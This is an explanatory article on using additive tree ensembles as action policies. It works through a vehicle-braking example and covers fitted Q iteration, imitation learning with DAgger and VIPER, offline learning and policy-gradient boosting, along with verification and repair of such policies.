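# Tree ensembles as action policies: how summed leaf values choose an action, and what this structure allows us to explain, prove and repair

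## What is a tree-ensemble policy, and how does it choose an action?

A tree-ensemble policy is a learned rule that uses many decision trees to choose actions. For each decision, every tree gives one number for each possible action. The policy adds up the numbers for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Tree ensembles are among the most widely used models in machine learning, mostly for classifying examples or predicting quantities. People have used them much less to control something step by step, for which they usually use neural networks. The interest in using tree ensembles this way comes largely from the addition, because one can take apart, reason about and adjust a sum of simple parts.

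A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, with a value for each of a fixed set of variables. An *action* is one of a finite list of things the controller can do. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. One test case in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, is a small wheeled robot. Its state includes the distances its sensors measure to nearby obstacles, and its three actions are to rotate left, rotate right and move forward. The policy picks an action, the robot carries it out, and the policy picks again based on the new state.

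A *decision tree* turns a state into a value through a series of tests. Each test compares one variable with one threshold ("is the speed below 2?") and has a yes branch and a no branch. Each branch leads either to another test or to a *leaf*, where the tests stop. In the trees discussed here, each leaf holds a *leaf value*, a list with one number per action. Since every test has exactly one answer in a given state, each state reaches exactly one leaf in each tree.

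An *additive tree ensemble* is a set of such trees whose leaf values we add. Suppose there are $M$ trees. Write $l_m(s)$ for the leaf that state $s$ reaches in tree $m$, and $\nu_l[a]$ for the entry for action $a$ in leaf $l$. The *score* of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nu_{l_m(s)}[a]$$

and the policy is

$$\pi(s)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a\in A(s)}\,Q(s,a),$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of actions that the environment permits in $s$, and "argmax" means the action with the highest score. Up to notation, this is the definition that Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, use. It does not depend on where the leaf values came from, whether from recorded values of actions or from imitation of an existing policy.

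Jain and colleagues instead give every action its own ensemble, with a single number at each leaf, and compare the totals. This is the same kind of policy, since a tree that belongs to one action is equivalent to a tree with zeros for all the others. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (Nilsson, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) departs further from the definition. It addresses problems in which each choice earns an immediate reward and there is no later state to plan for. The input includes a description of the action, so one ensemble runs once per action and predicts its reward. The methods also account for the uncertainty of each prediction, so that the learner tries actions it has little data on. The choice is therefore no longer a plain argmax.

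### The braking example

A vehicle approaches an obstacle. The state has two variables, the distance $d$ to the obstacle (0 to 10) and the speed $v$ (0 to 5), and the actions are *brake* and *go*. In each step $d$ falls by $v$. After that, braking lowers $v$ by 2, though not below 0, and going raises it by 1, though not above 5. A collision is any state with $d$ at or below 0. The policy has three trees, with leaf values in the order [brake, go]:

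- Tree 1: [3, 0] if $d$ is below 4, otherwise [0, 2].
- Tree 2: [0, 1] if $v$ is below 2, otherwise [2, 0].
- Tree 3: [0, 1] if $d$ is 6 or more. If $d$ is below 6, [0, 1] when $v$ is below 3 and [2, 0] otherwise.

At $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ the sum is [0, 2] + [2, 0] + [0, 1] = [2, 3], so the vehicle goes. At the same distance and $v=3.5$, Trees 1 and 2 contribute the same values, but the state reaches a different leaf of Tree 3. The sum is now [0, 2] + [2, 0] + [2, 0] = [4, 2], so the vehicle brakes.

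Going at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ is a mistake. One step later the vehicle is at $d=2.5$ with $v=3.5$, and on the step after that it hits the obstacle whatever it does. The rule is still a policy, because the definition doesn't require a policy to choose good actions.

Adding scores can also choose a different action from a majority vote. At $d=3$ and $v=1$, Trees 2 and 3 both give go a higher score than brake, so a majority vote would choose go. But they add only 1 each to go, while Tree 1 adds 3 to brake. The total scores are [3, 2], so the vehicle brakes.

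### Ties, forbidden actions and averages

The argmax gives a single action only if one score is strictly higher than all the others. Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* selects the action whose score equals the maximum, a rule that does not settle ties. The ensemble in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015), which sums preference values from several learners rather than from trees, breaks ties at random. Random tie-breaking does not assign one action to each state, so a policy in the strict sense needs a fixed rule, such as choosing the tied action that is listed first.

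The scores change only where the result of a test changes, so a tie usually covers a whole area of states, not just a thin boundary. The braking example has no ties, but if the value [2, 0] in Tree 2 were [3, 0], brake and go would both score 3 in every state with $d \ge 6$ and $v \ge 2$.

The chosen action can also change if the policy may choose only among *applicable actions*, those that the environment permits in the current state. Suppose the vehicle could not brake at a standstill. At $d=3$ and $v=0$ the scores are [3, 2], so the policy would choose brake without the restriction, but with it the vehicle goes. Jain and colleagues study policies of both kinds and show how to write the restriction as more trees. A *penalty tree* adds a large negative number to an action's score in the states where the policy must not choose that action. In the braking example every score lies between 0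 and 7, so a penalty of −8 is enough.

Most tree ensembles come from one of two training methods. For a *random forest*, the learner trains the trees separately on varied data and averages their outputs. In *gradient boosting*, it trains them one after another, each correcting the errors left by the sum so far, and adds the outputs. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) gives both formulas, which differ when choosing an action only in that the forest divides the sum by the number of trees. This division doesn't change which score is largest. At $d=5$ and $v=3.5$ the averages are about [1.33, 0.67], and the vehicle still brakes. Nilsson and colleagues therefore treat every ensemble as a sum and assume that a forest's leaf values already include the division. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the XGBoost software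 library, describes the two as the same model trained differently. Boosted trees are typically shallower, with a depth of 2 to 10 according to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, and boosting compensates by using more of them.

The equivalence has limits. Boosting software may add a constant starting score, which *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) includes in its definition. If the constant differs between actions, it can change which action is chosen, so we have to count it as an extra tree with a single leaf. The equivalence also requires that the policy always take the action with the top score. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) studies policies that instead choose at random, giving each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score (the "softmax"). Under that rule, the policy brakes with probability 0.88 if it uses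 the scores [4, 2], but 0.66 if it uses their averages over three trees. The random choice approaches the argmax only as the scores are multiplied by an ever larger factor.

### Boxes and output configurations

Every leaf corresponds to a *box*, a set of states defined by a lower and an upper limit on each variable. The tests on the path to the leaf give these limits. For example, the box of the [2, 0] leaf in Tree 3 contains the states with $d$ below 6 and $v$ at least 3. Some limits may be missing, as in Tree 1, which does not test the speed.

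The list of leaves that a state reaches, one per tree, is its *output configuration*, and it determines the state's scores. The states that share an output configuration are exactly those in the overlap of its leaves' boxes, which is itself a box. The ensemble's output is therefore the same everywhere in that box, as Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. A tree ensemble thus divides even an infinite set of states into finitely many boxes with constant scores.

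Some combinations of leaves are not output configurations, because no state reaches all the leaves in them. The braking example has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, but no state has $d$ both below 4 and at least 6. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proves a lemma that makes such cases easy to find: if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, then all the boxes share a point. This holds because we can treat each variable separately. On a single variable the boxes are intervals, and if every pair overlaps, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, so any value between those limits is in all the intervals.

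So it is enough to look for pairs of leaves that exclude each other. In the braking example there are two such pairs between different trees. The leaf for $d$ below 4 in Tree 1 excludes the leaf for $d$ of 6 or more in Tree 3, which removes two combinations, one for each leaf of Tree 2. The leaf for $v$ below 2 in Tree 2 excludes the leaf for $v$ of 3 or more in Tree 3, and this removes another two. Eight remain:

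| Distance | Speed | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Scores [brake, go] | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | below 2 | [3, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [3, 2] | brake |
| below 4 | 2 to below 3 | [3, 0] | [2, 0] | [0, 1] | [5, 1] | brake |
| below 4 | 3 or more | [3, 0] | [2, 0] | [2, 0] | [7, 0] | brake |
| 4 to below 6 | below 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 4] | go |
| 4 to below 6 | 2 to below 3 | [0, 2] | [2, 0] | [0, 1] | [2, 3] | go |
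| 4 to below 6 | 3 or more | [0, 2] | [2, 0] | [2, 0] | [4, 2] | brake |
| 6 or more | below 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 4] | go |
| 6 or more | 2 or more | [0, 2] | [2, 0] | [0, 1] | [2, 3] | go |

The table specifies the policy completely. The vehicle brakes if $d < 4$, or if $4 \le d < 6$ and $v \ge 3$. Otherwise it goes. An action's *policy region* is the set of all states in which the policy chooses that action. Here the policy region of brake consists of four of the boxes, which together form an L-shape. In general, a policy region is a collection of boxes, possibly very many.

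The scores are constant on a box of this kind, but the chosen action can still change if the set of applicable actions changes inside the box. That would happen in the top row of the table if the vehicle could not brake at a standstill.

The number of output configurations grows quickly as trees are added. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) counts them for boosted ensembles on a California housing dataset with eight variables. Each tree had a depth of at most 5, and so at most 32 leaves. There were 62,248 output configurations with six trees, 173,826 with seven and 385,214 with eight, compared with 20,600 examples in the data. Six trees with 32 leaves each could in principle form about a billion combinations, so nearly all combinations are impossible. Even so, the count more than doubled with each extra tree, and ensembles in practical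 use are much larger.

### Margins

The choice depends only on differences between scores. The *margin* of action $a$ over action $b$ in a state is the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$. Because both scores are sums over the same trees, one can subtract tree by tree:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\nu_{l_m(s)}[a]-\nu_{l_m(s)}[b]\bigr).$$

The margin is therefore the output of another additive tree ensemble. It has the same tests, but a single number at each leaf.

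The leaf margins for brake over go are +3 and −2 in Tree 1, −1 and +2 in Tree 2, and −1, −1 and +2 in Tree 3. At $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ the total margin is −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, so the vehicle goes. At $v=3.5$ it is −2 + 2 + 2 = +2, so the vehicle brakes. The sum shows that the whole change of 3 comes from Tree 3. Only the differences between action scores affect the policy, so adding 10 to both entries of a leaf changes nothing. With two actions, a single margin determines the choice, and boosting software for two classes builds just one ensemble and uses the sign of its sum to choose the class.

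With three or more actions, the policy chooses an action only in states where its margins over *all* the others are positive. Devos and colleagues give an example with three trees that classify people by age, height and body mass index. For one person, the totals for classes 0, 1 and 2 are [15, 6, 18], so class 0 beats class 1 but loses to class 2. For another, they are [16, 20, 8], so class 0 beats class 2 but loses to class 1. Class 0 doesn't beat both for any input. If these classes were actions, the policy would never take action 0, even though its margin over each of the other two is positive in some state.

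### Single trees and neural networks

A single decision tree can also serve as a policy, and it needs no scores because each leaf can hold an action. The braking policy fits into a tree with four leaves: brake if $d$ is below 4, go if $d$ is 6 or more, and in between, go if $v$ is below 3 and brake otherwise. Any ensemble without a separate restriction on applicable actions can be converted into such a tree mechanically. The procedure attaches a copy of Tree 2 below each leaf of Tree 1, a copy of Tree 3 below each leaf of the result, and so on, and cuts the branches that no state can reach. This produces one leaf per output configuration, which means eight leaves in the braking example before any simplification and 385,214 for the housing ensemble with eight trees. An ensemble is a compact way to write down what may be an enormous single tree, but no single leaf of the ensemble contains the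 decision, which is also why large ensembles are hard for people to read.

A tree ensemble differs from a neural network in which states each learned number can affect. A network computes its scores in layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. Cascioli and colleagues observe that a decision by a tree ensemble involves one leaf per tree, while any weight of a network may influence its output. Changing the [2, 0] leaf of Tree 3, for example, changes the scores for states with $d$ below 6 and $v$ of at least 3, and for no others. "Any weight" is slightly too strong for the common type of network whose units output zero whenever their input is negative, since the weights that lead out of such a unit have no effect in that state. But which units are at zero depends on other weights, so a weight has no fixed box of states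 as a leaf does.

Networks of this type also divide the state space into regions. For tasks where the action is a quantity such as a force, *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the action as a linear function of the state inside each region. The output can therefore vary within a region, whereas the scores of a tree ensemble are constant within a box and jump at its edge. At $d=5$, go leads by 1 for every speed from 2 up to but not including 3, and brake leads by 2 at exactly 3. Chen and colleagues note that because of such jumps, existing techniques for proving facts about neural networks do not apply directly to trees. Methods for tree ensembles work with the boxes instead.

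## How can such a policy be learned from recorded action values or from a teacher?

Training software for tree ensembles solves regression problems. Given example inputs with the right outputs, it builds trees whose sum comes close to those outputs. Control problems don't supply such examples, because nobody knows in advance what each action is worth in each state. Learners commonly compute the outputs from a record of past states, actions and rewards, or copy them from a *teacher*, an existing policy (usually a neural network) that performs well.

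### Fitted Q iteration

A *reward* is a number that the controller earns at each step, and the aim is to collect as much as possible over time. The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. Later rewards count for less: a *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies them once for each step of delay. Action values satisfy

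$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The action with the highest $Q^*$ is the best one, so an ensemble whose scores approximate $Q^*$ closely enough gives a good policy through the usual argmax.

The difficulty is that $Q^*$ stands on both sides of the equation. *Fitted Q iteration*, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, tested with several kinds of tree, starts from a guess of zero everywhere and improves it in rounds. The data are *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In round $N$ the algorithm computes a target for every transition,

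$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_{N-1}(s',a'),$$

and fits a new ensemble $\hat Q_N$ that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$. If the transition ends the task, the target is just $r$.

Suppose that in the braking example a step of going earns 1, a step of braking earns 0 and any step that ends in a collision earns −10, with $\gamma=0.9$. Four recorded transitions give these targets:

| Distance, speed | Action | Reward | Next state | Target, round 1 | Target, round 2 |
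|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2.5 | go | 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 1 | −8 |
| 5, 2.5 | brake | 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2.5, 3.5 | go | −10 | collision | −10 | −10 |
| 2.5, 3.5 | brake | −10 | collision | −10 | −10 |

In round 1 the old guess is zero, so the targets are the rewards. For simplicity, we use one tree per action, and each tree splits its two examples at a speed of 3. The go tree then predicts 1 below that speed and −10 from 3 upwards, and the brake tree predicts 0 and −10 for the same ranges. A policy using these trees would go at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$, the mistake from the previous section, because the values include only the immediate reward.

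In round 2, the targets cover two steps. Going leads to a state where both actions score −10, so its target becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. Braking leads to $d=2.5$ and $v=0.5$, where the trees predict 1 for go and 0 for brake, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The new trees give braking the higher score.

No recorded transition starts at $d=2.5$ and $v=0.5$, so the result depends on how the trees generalise. A split on distance at 3.75 would separate the examples just as well, but the trees would then predict −10 for that state, braking would get a target of −9, and the vehicle would go instead of braking. If the ensemble averages one tree of each kind, the target for braking is −4.05, which is still above −8. Much of the benefit of an ensemble comes from averaging out arbitrary splits like these.

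After the last round, the policy chooses the action to which the final ensemble assigns the highest value. Ernst and colleagues often fitted a separate ensemble of 50 trees for each action, and Jain and colleagues also use one ensemble per action. If the action is instead an input to the trees, fixing the action determines the result of every test on it, so each action again has its own ensemble.

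### How the maximum spreads errors

If the third transition is removed, the record no longer shows what happens when the vehicle goes at $d=2.5$ and $v=3.5$. The go tree then has only one example, so it predicts the same value everywhere, 1 after the first round. The target for going at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because the maximum takes the unsupported 1 over the correct −10. The target rises to 2.71 in the next round and approaches 10 in later rounds. The value of braking is always 1 lower, so the policy chooses to go and the vehicle hits the obstacle, even though the predicted reward increases every round.

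Random errors have a similar effect, even where there are data. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. This excess carries over from each round to the next.

Trees limit the damage because a leaf that averages its targets can't predict a value outside their range. If no reward is larger than $B$ in size, no value is larger than $B/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in the example. This bound holds for forests but not for boosted sums, which can overshoot their targets. Ernst and colleagues saw the values diverge to infinity with some regression methods other than trees. They also proved that the values converge if the tree structures stay fixed and only the leaf values change between rounds. Growing new trees in every round loses this guarantee, but it gave better policies in their experiments.

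In one test, a car has to reach the top of a hill. A thousand episodes of random driving produced 58,090 transitions, only 18 of which reached the top at an acceptable speed. The learned policy scored about 0.295 on average over a grid of starting states, compared with 0.360 for the best possible policy. The learned policy was optimal from the bottom of the hill, where all the recorded episodes began. The learned values were least accurate in areas with few recordings.

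A policy doesn't always need accurate values, though, because an error changes the chosen action only if it changes which action has the highest value. In a simpler task, where a point moves left or right along a line, Ernst and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the two sides of the value equation. It was 1.96 for a single pruned tree and 0.60 for the best ensemble, but the resulting policies scored within about 1% of each other.

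Computing the maximum also takes time, especially if the action is continuous and there are many possible values to compare. In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration*, Hofer and Gimbert (2016) wanted policies for small football-playing robots with little computing power. They converted the forest of action values into a single tree that holds the actions themselves, and pruned it to limit its size.

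### Boosted action values

Fitted Q iteration discards its ensemble after each round and grows a new one from the same data. Abel, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains*, keep the ensemble and add to it. After each episode their method computes, for every step, the residual

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')-\hat Q(s,a).$$

It fits one small tree to these residuals and adds the tree, scaled by a step size, to the sum. The enlarged ensemble chooses most of the actions in the next episode, so the new data come from states that the current policy reaches.

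In the braking example, going when $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ has a score of 1 after round 1 and a new target of −8, so the residual is −9. Abel and colleagues start with a step size of 0.15. With that step size, a tree that fits the residual exactly lowers the score to −0.35, which is already below the score of 0 for braking.

One of their tasks was to cross a 6 × 6 grid in the game Minecraft using camera images. After 100 episodes, the boosted policy earned −34.22 on average, close to the optimum of about −31, while the best method that retrained its model in batches earned about −119.5. This comparison is not entirely clean, because the batch methods retrained on only the five latest episodes, whereas fitted Q iteration normally reuses the whole record. The result also depended on a new exploration rule, which favours actions the agent has rarely tried in similar states. With ordinary random exploration,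 the boosted policy earned −82.77.

A small study in *Policy as Data* (2026) uses XGBoost to predict *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. One variant keeps adding trees to a running sum, and another refits on a store of recent data. Both turn the predicted advantages into a softmax policy. Policy-gradient boosting, the subject of the next section, adjusts the policy directly by trial and error.

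### Offline learning without the maximum

*Offline* reinforcement learning works from a fixed record. The learner can't try an action and find out that its value was too high, so the error from the missing third transition would never correct itself. Koirala and Fleming (2024), in *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*, avoid the problem by not estimating action values at all. They use XGBoost to predict the recorded action from the state, and weight each example by how well things went afterwards. The ensemble $\pi$ minimises

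$$\sum_{n}\bigl(a_n-\pi(s_n)\bigr)^2\,\tilde R_n^{\,p},$$

where $\tilde R_n$ is the discounted reward from that step onwards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $p=0$ every example counts equally, and the policy copies good and bad behaviour alike. A higher $p$ favours the more successful parts of the record. In a second version, the trees receive the time step and the total reward still to come as extra inputs. The user then asks for a high total at the start of a run, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

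The actions in most of these tasks are quantities such as forces at a robot's joints, so the sum of the leaf values is the action itself and there is no argmax.

On simulated walking and running tasks, training took 21 seconds on average for the weighted version and 104 seconds for the other. The results depended heavily on the quality of the record. With recordings of an expert on the Hopper task, the weighted version scored 111 on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's score, and the best of three neural methods scored 103. With recordings of a mediocre policy on the HalfCheetah task, the trees scored 42 and the best neural method 69, probably because training the trees can favour the better actions in the record but cannot find improvements on them. The comparison also somewhat favours the trees, since Koirala and Fleming stopped the neural methods after an hour of training. Still,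 the weighting clearly has an effect, since weighted trees scored 65 in the smallest of three maze tasks and unweighted ones 9.

Polenciuc (2025), in *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, reproduced most of the results for the version that asks for a total reward, but found that small changes in the requested return can greatly change the score. For the same large single tree, lowering the request from 0.90 to 0.85 of the reference cut the score from 114 to 59. XGBoost ensembles behaved more regularly, but their scores also peaked sharply at particular requests.

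### Imitation and the DAgger loop

We can use imitation when we already have a good policy, the *teacher*, but would rather have it in the form of trees. The basic method is to run the teacher, record the states it visits and its value for each action in those states, and fit a tree ensemble, the *student*, with one output per action. The planning policies that Jain and colleagues verify were also learned by imitation.

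If the teacher gives only an action, the trees can learn to predict that action instead. Values carry more information, but fitting them more closely does not guarantee better agreement on actions. Suppose the teacher's values for [brake, go] are [0.9, −8]. Trees that predict [−1, −5] are far off on both values but still choose to brake. If the teacher's values are [0.5, 0.4], trees that predict [0.4, 0.5] are off by only 0.1 on each but choose to go when the teacher would brake.

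*Fidelity* measures the choices directly. It is the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action, usually on states that the learner did not use for training:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[\pi_{\text{student}}(s_i)=\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s_i)\bigr].$$

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained single trees to imitate neural policies for groups of drones. Fidelity was 97.9% when the trees could test purpose-built variables, such as the distance to the nearest target, but 78.2% with only the raw observations. A tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many small splits to represent a distance that depends on several coordinates.

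Fidelity also depends on where the states come from. Suppose a careful teacher never drives faster than 3, and the student once goes by mistake at $d=8$ and $v=2.5$. It arrives at $d=5.5$ and $v=3.5$. No such state appears in the teacher's runs, so the student has no examples to learn from. Braking twice would still stop the vehicle safely at $d=0.5$, but if the student goes again, it will crash.

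*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the cost of this drift. If a student disagrees with its teacher in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the *teacher* visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps the student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. Roughly, there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. With $T=100$ and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10.

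Their answer is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student.
2. Let the student act, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new student on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

The loop returns the student that does best on a validation test. It needs a teacher that can give an action for any state, which is easy for a neural network but laborious for a human expert. In the example, the teacher would label the state at $d=5.5$ and $v=3.5$ "brake", and the next student would learn from that label.

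With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error on states that the students reach and $u$ is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over right afterwards. $u$ is small if the teacher can recover within a few steps. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as going at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ can, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

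### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

*VIPER*, the method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, concentrates the training data on such states. It runs the DAgger loop, but before training each tree it resamples the data, drawing each state with a probability proportional to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q$ holds the teacher's action values, and $V(s)$ is the value of the action that the teacher chooses. The weight is therefore the value lost by taking the worst action instead. If we use the round 2 targets from the braking example as the teacher's values, the state at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$ has a weight of 0.9 − (−8) = 8.9. At $d=2.5$ and $v=3.5$ the weight is 0, because both actions lead to a collision and have the same value.

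Bastani and colleagues tested this on single trees. For the Atari game Pong, with positions and velocities as inputs, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored the maximum of 21, matching its neural teacher. DAgger without weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On a simulated half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, close to the teacher's 4,189. On cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single test scored the maximum of 200, while fitted Q iteration reached only 104.3 after 200,000 runs. But that version of fitted Q iteration used a neural network for the action values and one tree for the policy, so we can infer little from this result about the forests of Ernst and colleagues.

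Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover trees, so VIPER is a heuristic. Its weights can also overstate how much a mistake matters. If one of three actions is disastrous and the other two are equally good, the state gets a high weight even if the student only confuses the two good ones. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) states a more exact objective, for a tree that decides when an overloaded AI service should lower its quality. The objective measures how much worse the tree's choice is than the best choice in each state, weighted by how often the system is in that state, so confusing two equally good actions adds nothing to it.

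Current work also applies the idea to sums of trees. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to imitate a neural controller for a Belgian offshore wind farm. Every minute, the controller sets how far the farm's output should depart from the plan, and the farm gains or loses money depending on whether this helps balance the grid. The student is an *explainable boosting machine*, a boosted ensemble equivalent to a sum of functions of one or two variables each. It outputs a quantity of power, so here too the policy uses no argmax.

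During training, Bruninx and colleagues give each squared error a weight that grows with the extra profit earned compared with a simple price-threshold rule. They use extra profit rather than raw earnings because some situations lose money whatever the controller does. This measure is still rougher than VIPER's because it reflects how a period turned out, not how much worse a different action would have been.

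In a simulation over six months of test data, with real measurements from the farm, the weighted student cut the cost of imbalances by 82%, compared with 93% for the teacher and 54% for the threshold rule. An unweighted student with the same structure matched the teacher's actions equally well ($R^2$ was 0.57 for both, where 1 is a perfect match), but its average cost was €0.63 per installed megawatt per 15-minute period, compared with €0.58 for the weighted student. The weighting therefore gave a modest saving of about 8%. A student without the restrictions that experts had placed on both of these students had a lower average cost, €0.36.

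### Fidelity, reward and safety

Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which a student with high fidelity to the teacher earns far less reward than one with low fidelity. The states form a row. The teacher walks left for many steps and then, in one state, steps down to collect a reward of $T$. A student that always walks left earns nothing, although it disagrees with the teacher only in that state. One that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches a reward at the other end of the row that is less than 1 below $T$.

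A tree can do better by disagreeing with its teacher, since the teacher may be poor. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares trees of up to 1,024 leaves with their neural teachers. The trees earned similar rewards to their teachers in most tasks, but much lower rewards on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. On LunarLander, the tree did much better than its teacher, possibly because the teacher had overfitted.

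Safety is a harder test than reward because it depends on the worst state the policy can reach, whereas fidelity is an average. At a fidelity of 97.9%, a run of 200 decisions contains about four disagreements. They could all fall on an open stretch of road, or one could fall at $d=5$ and $v=2.5$. After verifying safety properties of their trees, Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original neural policies as a separate check and found that the probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence for those drones, but simulation can miss rare failures.

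One of VIPER's own trees had such a failure. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test runs, as its teacher did. But a solver that searched all permitted starting states found one from which the tree loses. The ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The neural teacher did not lose from that start. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree to select a safer action in that situation, and the solver then proved that the repaired policy never loses.

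## Can trees learn by trial and error, and do they perform as well as neural networks?

Fitted Q iteration needs a record of past runs, and imitation needs a teacher. A new task may offer neither, so the controller has to learn from the results of its own actions. Neural networks usually do this with *policy-gradient* methods. The policy acts partly at random, and the learner makes actions that turned out well more likely and actions that turned out badly less likely. Trees can learn this way through *policy-gradient boosting*, which adds one tree for each small improvement to the policy. Boosted trees match or beat networks on many tasks where each input has a clear meaning of its own, but they tend to do worse where the controller must first combine raw inputs.

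### How one update works

During training, a softmax replaces the argmax. It gives action $a$ the probability

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

where $Q$ is the score, as before. The learner therefore tries every action now and then. The softmax also makes behaviour depend smoothly on the scores. Under an argmax, a small change in a score has no effect until one action overtakes another, so there is no slope to climb.

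To improve a network, the learner computes how the expected reward depends on each weight and shifts all the weights a little. This doesn't work for the tests in a tree. Moving the threshold in Tree 1 of the braking example from 4 to 4.01 changes nothing for any recorded state, unless its distance happens to lie between the two. Boosting avoids the problem by taking the gradient with respect to the scores. For each visited state, the learner computes how fast the expected reward would rise if the score of each action went up:

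$$g(s,a)=p(a\mid s)\,\bigl(q(s,a)-\bar q(s)\bigr).$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and $\bar q(s)$ is the average of these values over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. An action that is better than average gets a positive number. One round then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
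2. Estimate $g$ for the recorded states.
3. Fit a regression tree to these estimates, with one output per action.
4. Multiply the leaf values by a small step size and add the tree to the ensemble.

Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, and $g$ does not account for this. A theorem from the policy-gradient literature shows that the direction is still right on average as long as the recorded states come from the current policy, so each round collects new data.

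In the state $d=5$, $v=2.5$, the scores for [brake, go] are [2, 3], and going is a mistake. The softmax gives brake a probability of 0.27 and go 0.73. If we use the targets from round 2 of fitted Q iteration, 0.9 and −8, as the action values, their average weighted by these probabilities is −5.61. The gradient is then 0.27 × (0.9 + 5.61) = 1.75 for brake and 0.73 × (−8 + 5.61) = −1.75 for go. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become [2.175, 2.825], and the probability of braking rises to 0.34. If the action values stay the same, brake has the higher score after two more updates, and an argmax policy would then brake.

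The new tree also changes the scores in other states. Suppose the only other recorded state is $d=2.5$, $v=3.5$, where both actions end in a collision worth −10, so both gradients are 0. A tree with a single test could separate the two recorded states at a speed of 3. Its leaf for lower speeds would then also cover $d=9$, $v=1$, where going is right, and move the scores there from [0, 4] to [0.175, 3.825]. Go still scores much higher, and later trees can undo the change once the policy has visited such states. A small step size keeps these side effects small.

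Mistakes take longer to correct when the policy gives the wrong action a high probability. For two actions, the size of the gradient is the product of their probabilities times the difference between their values. If the scores had been [0, 6], the gradient would have been 0.02 instead of 1.75, because the policy would almost never brake.

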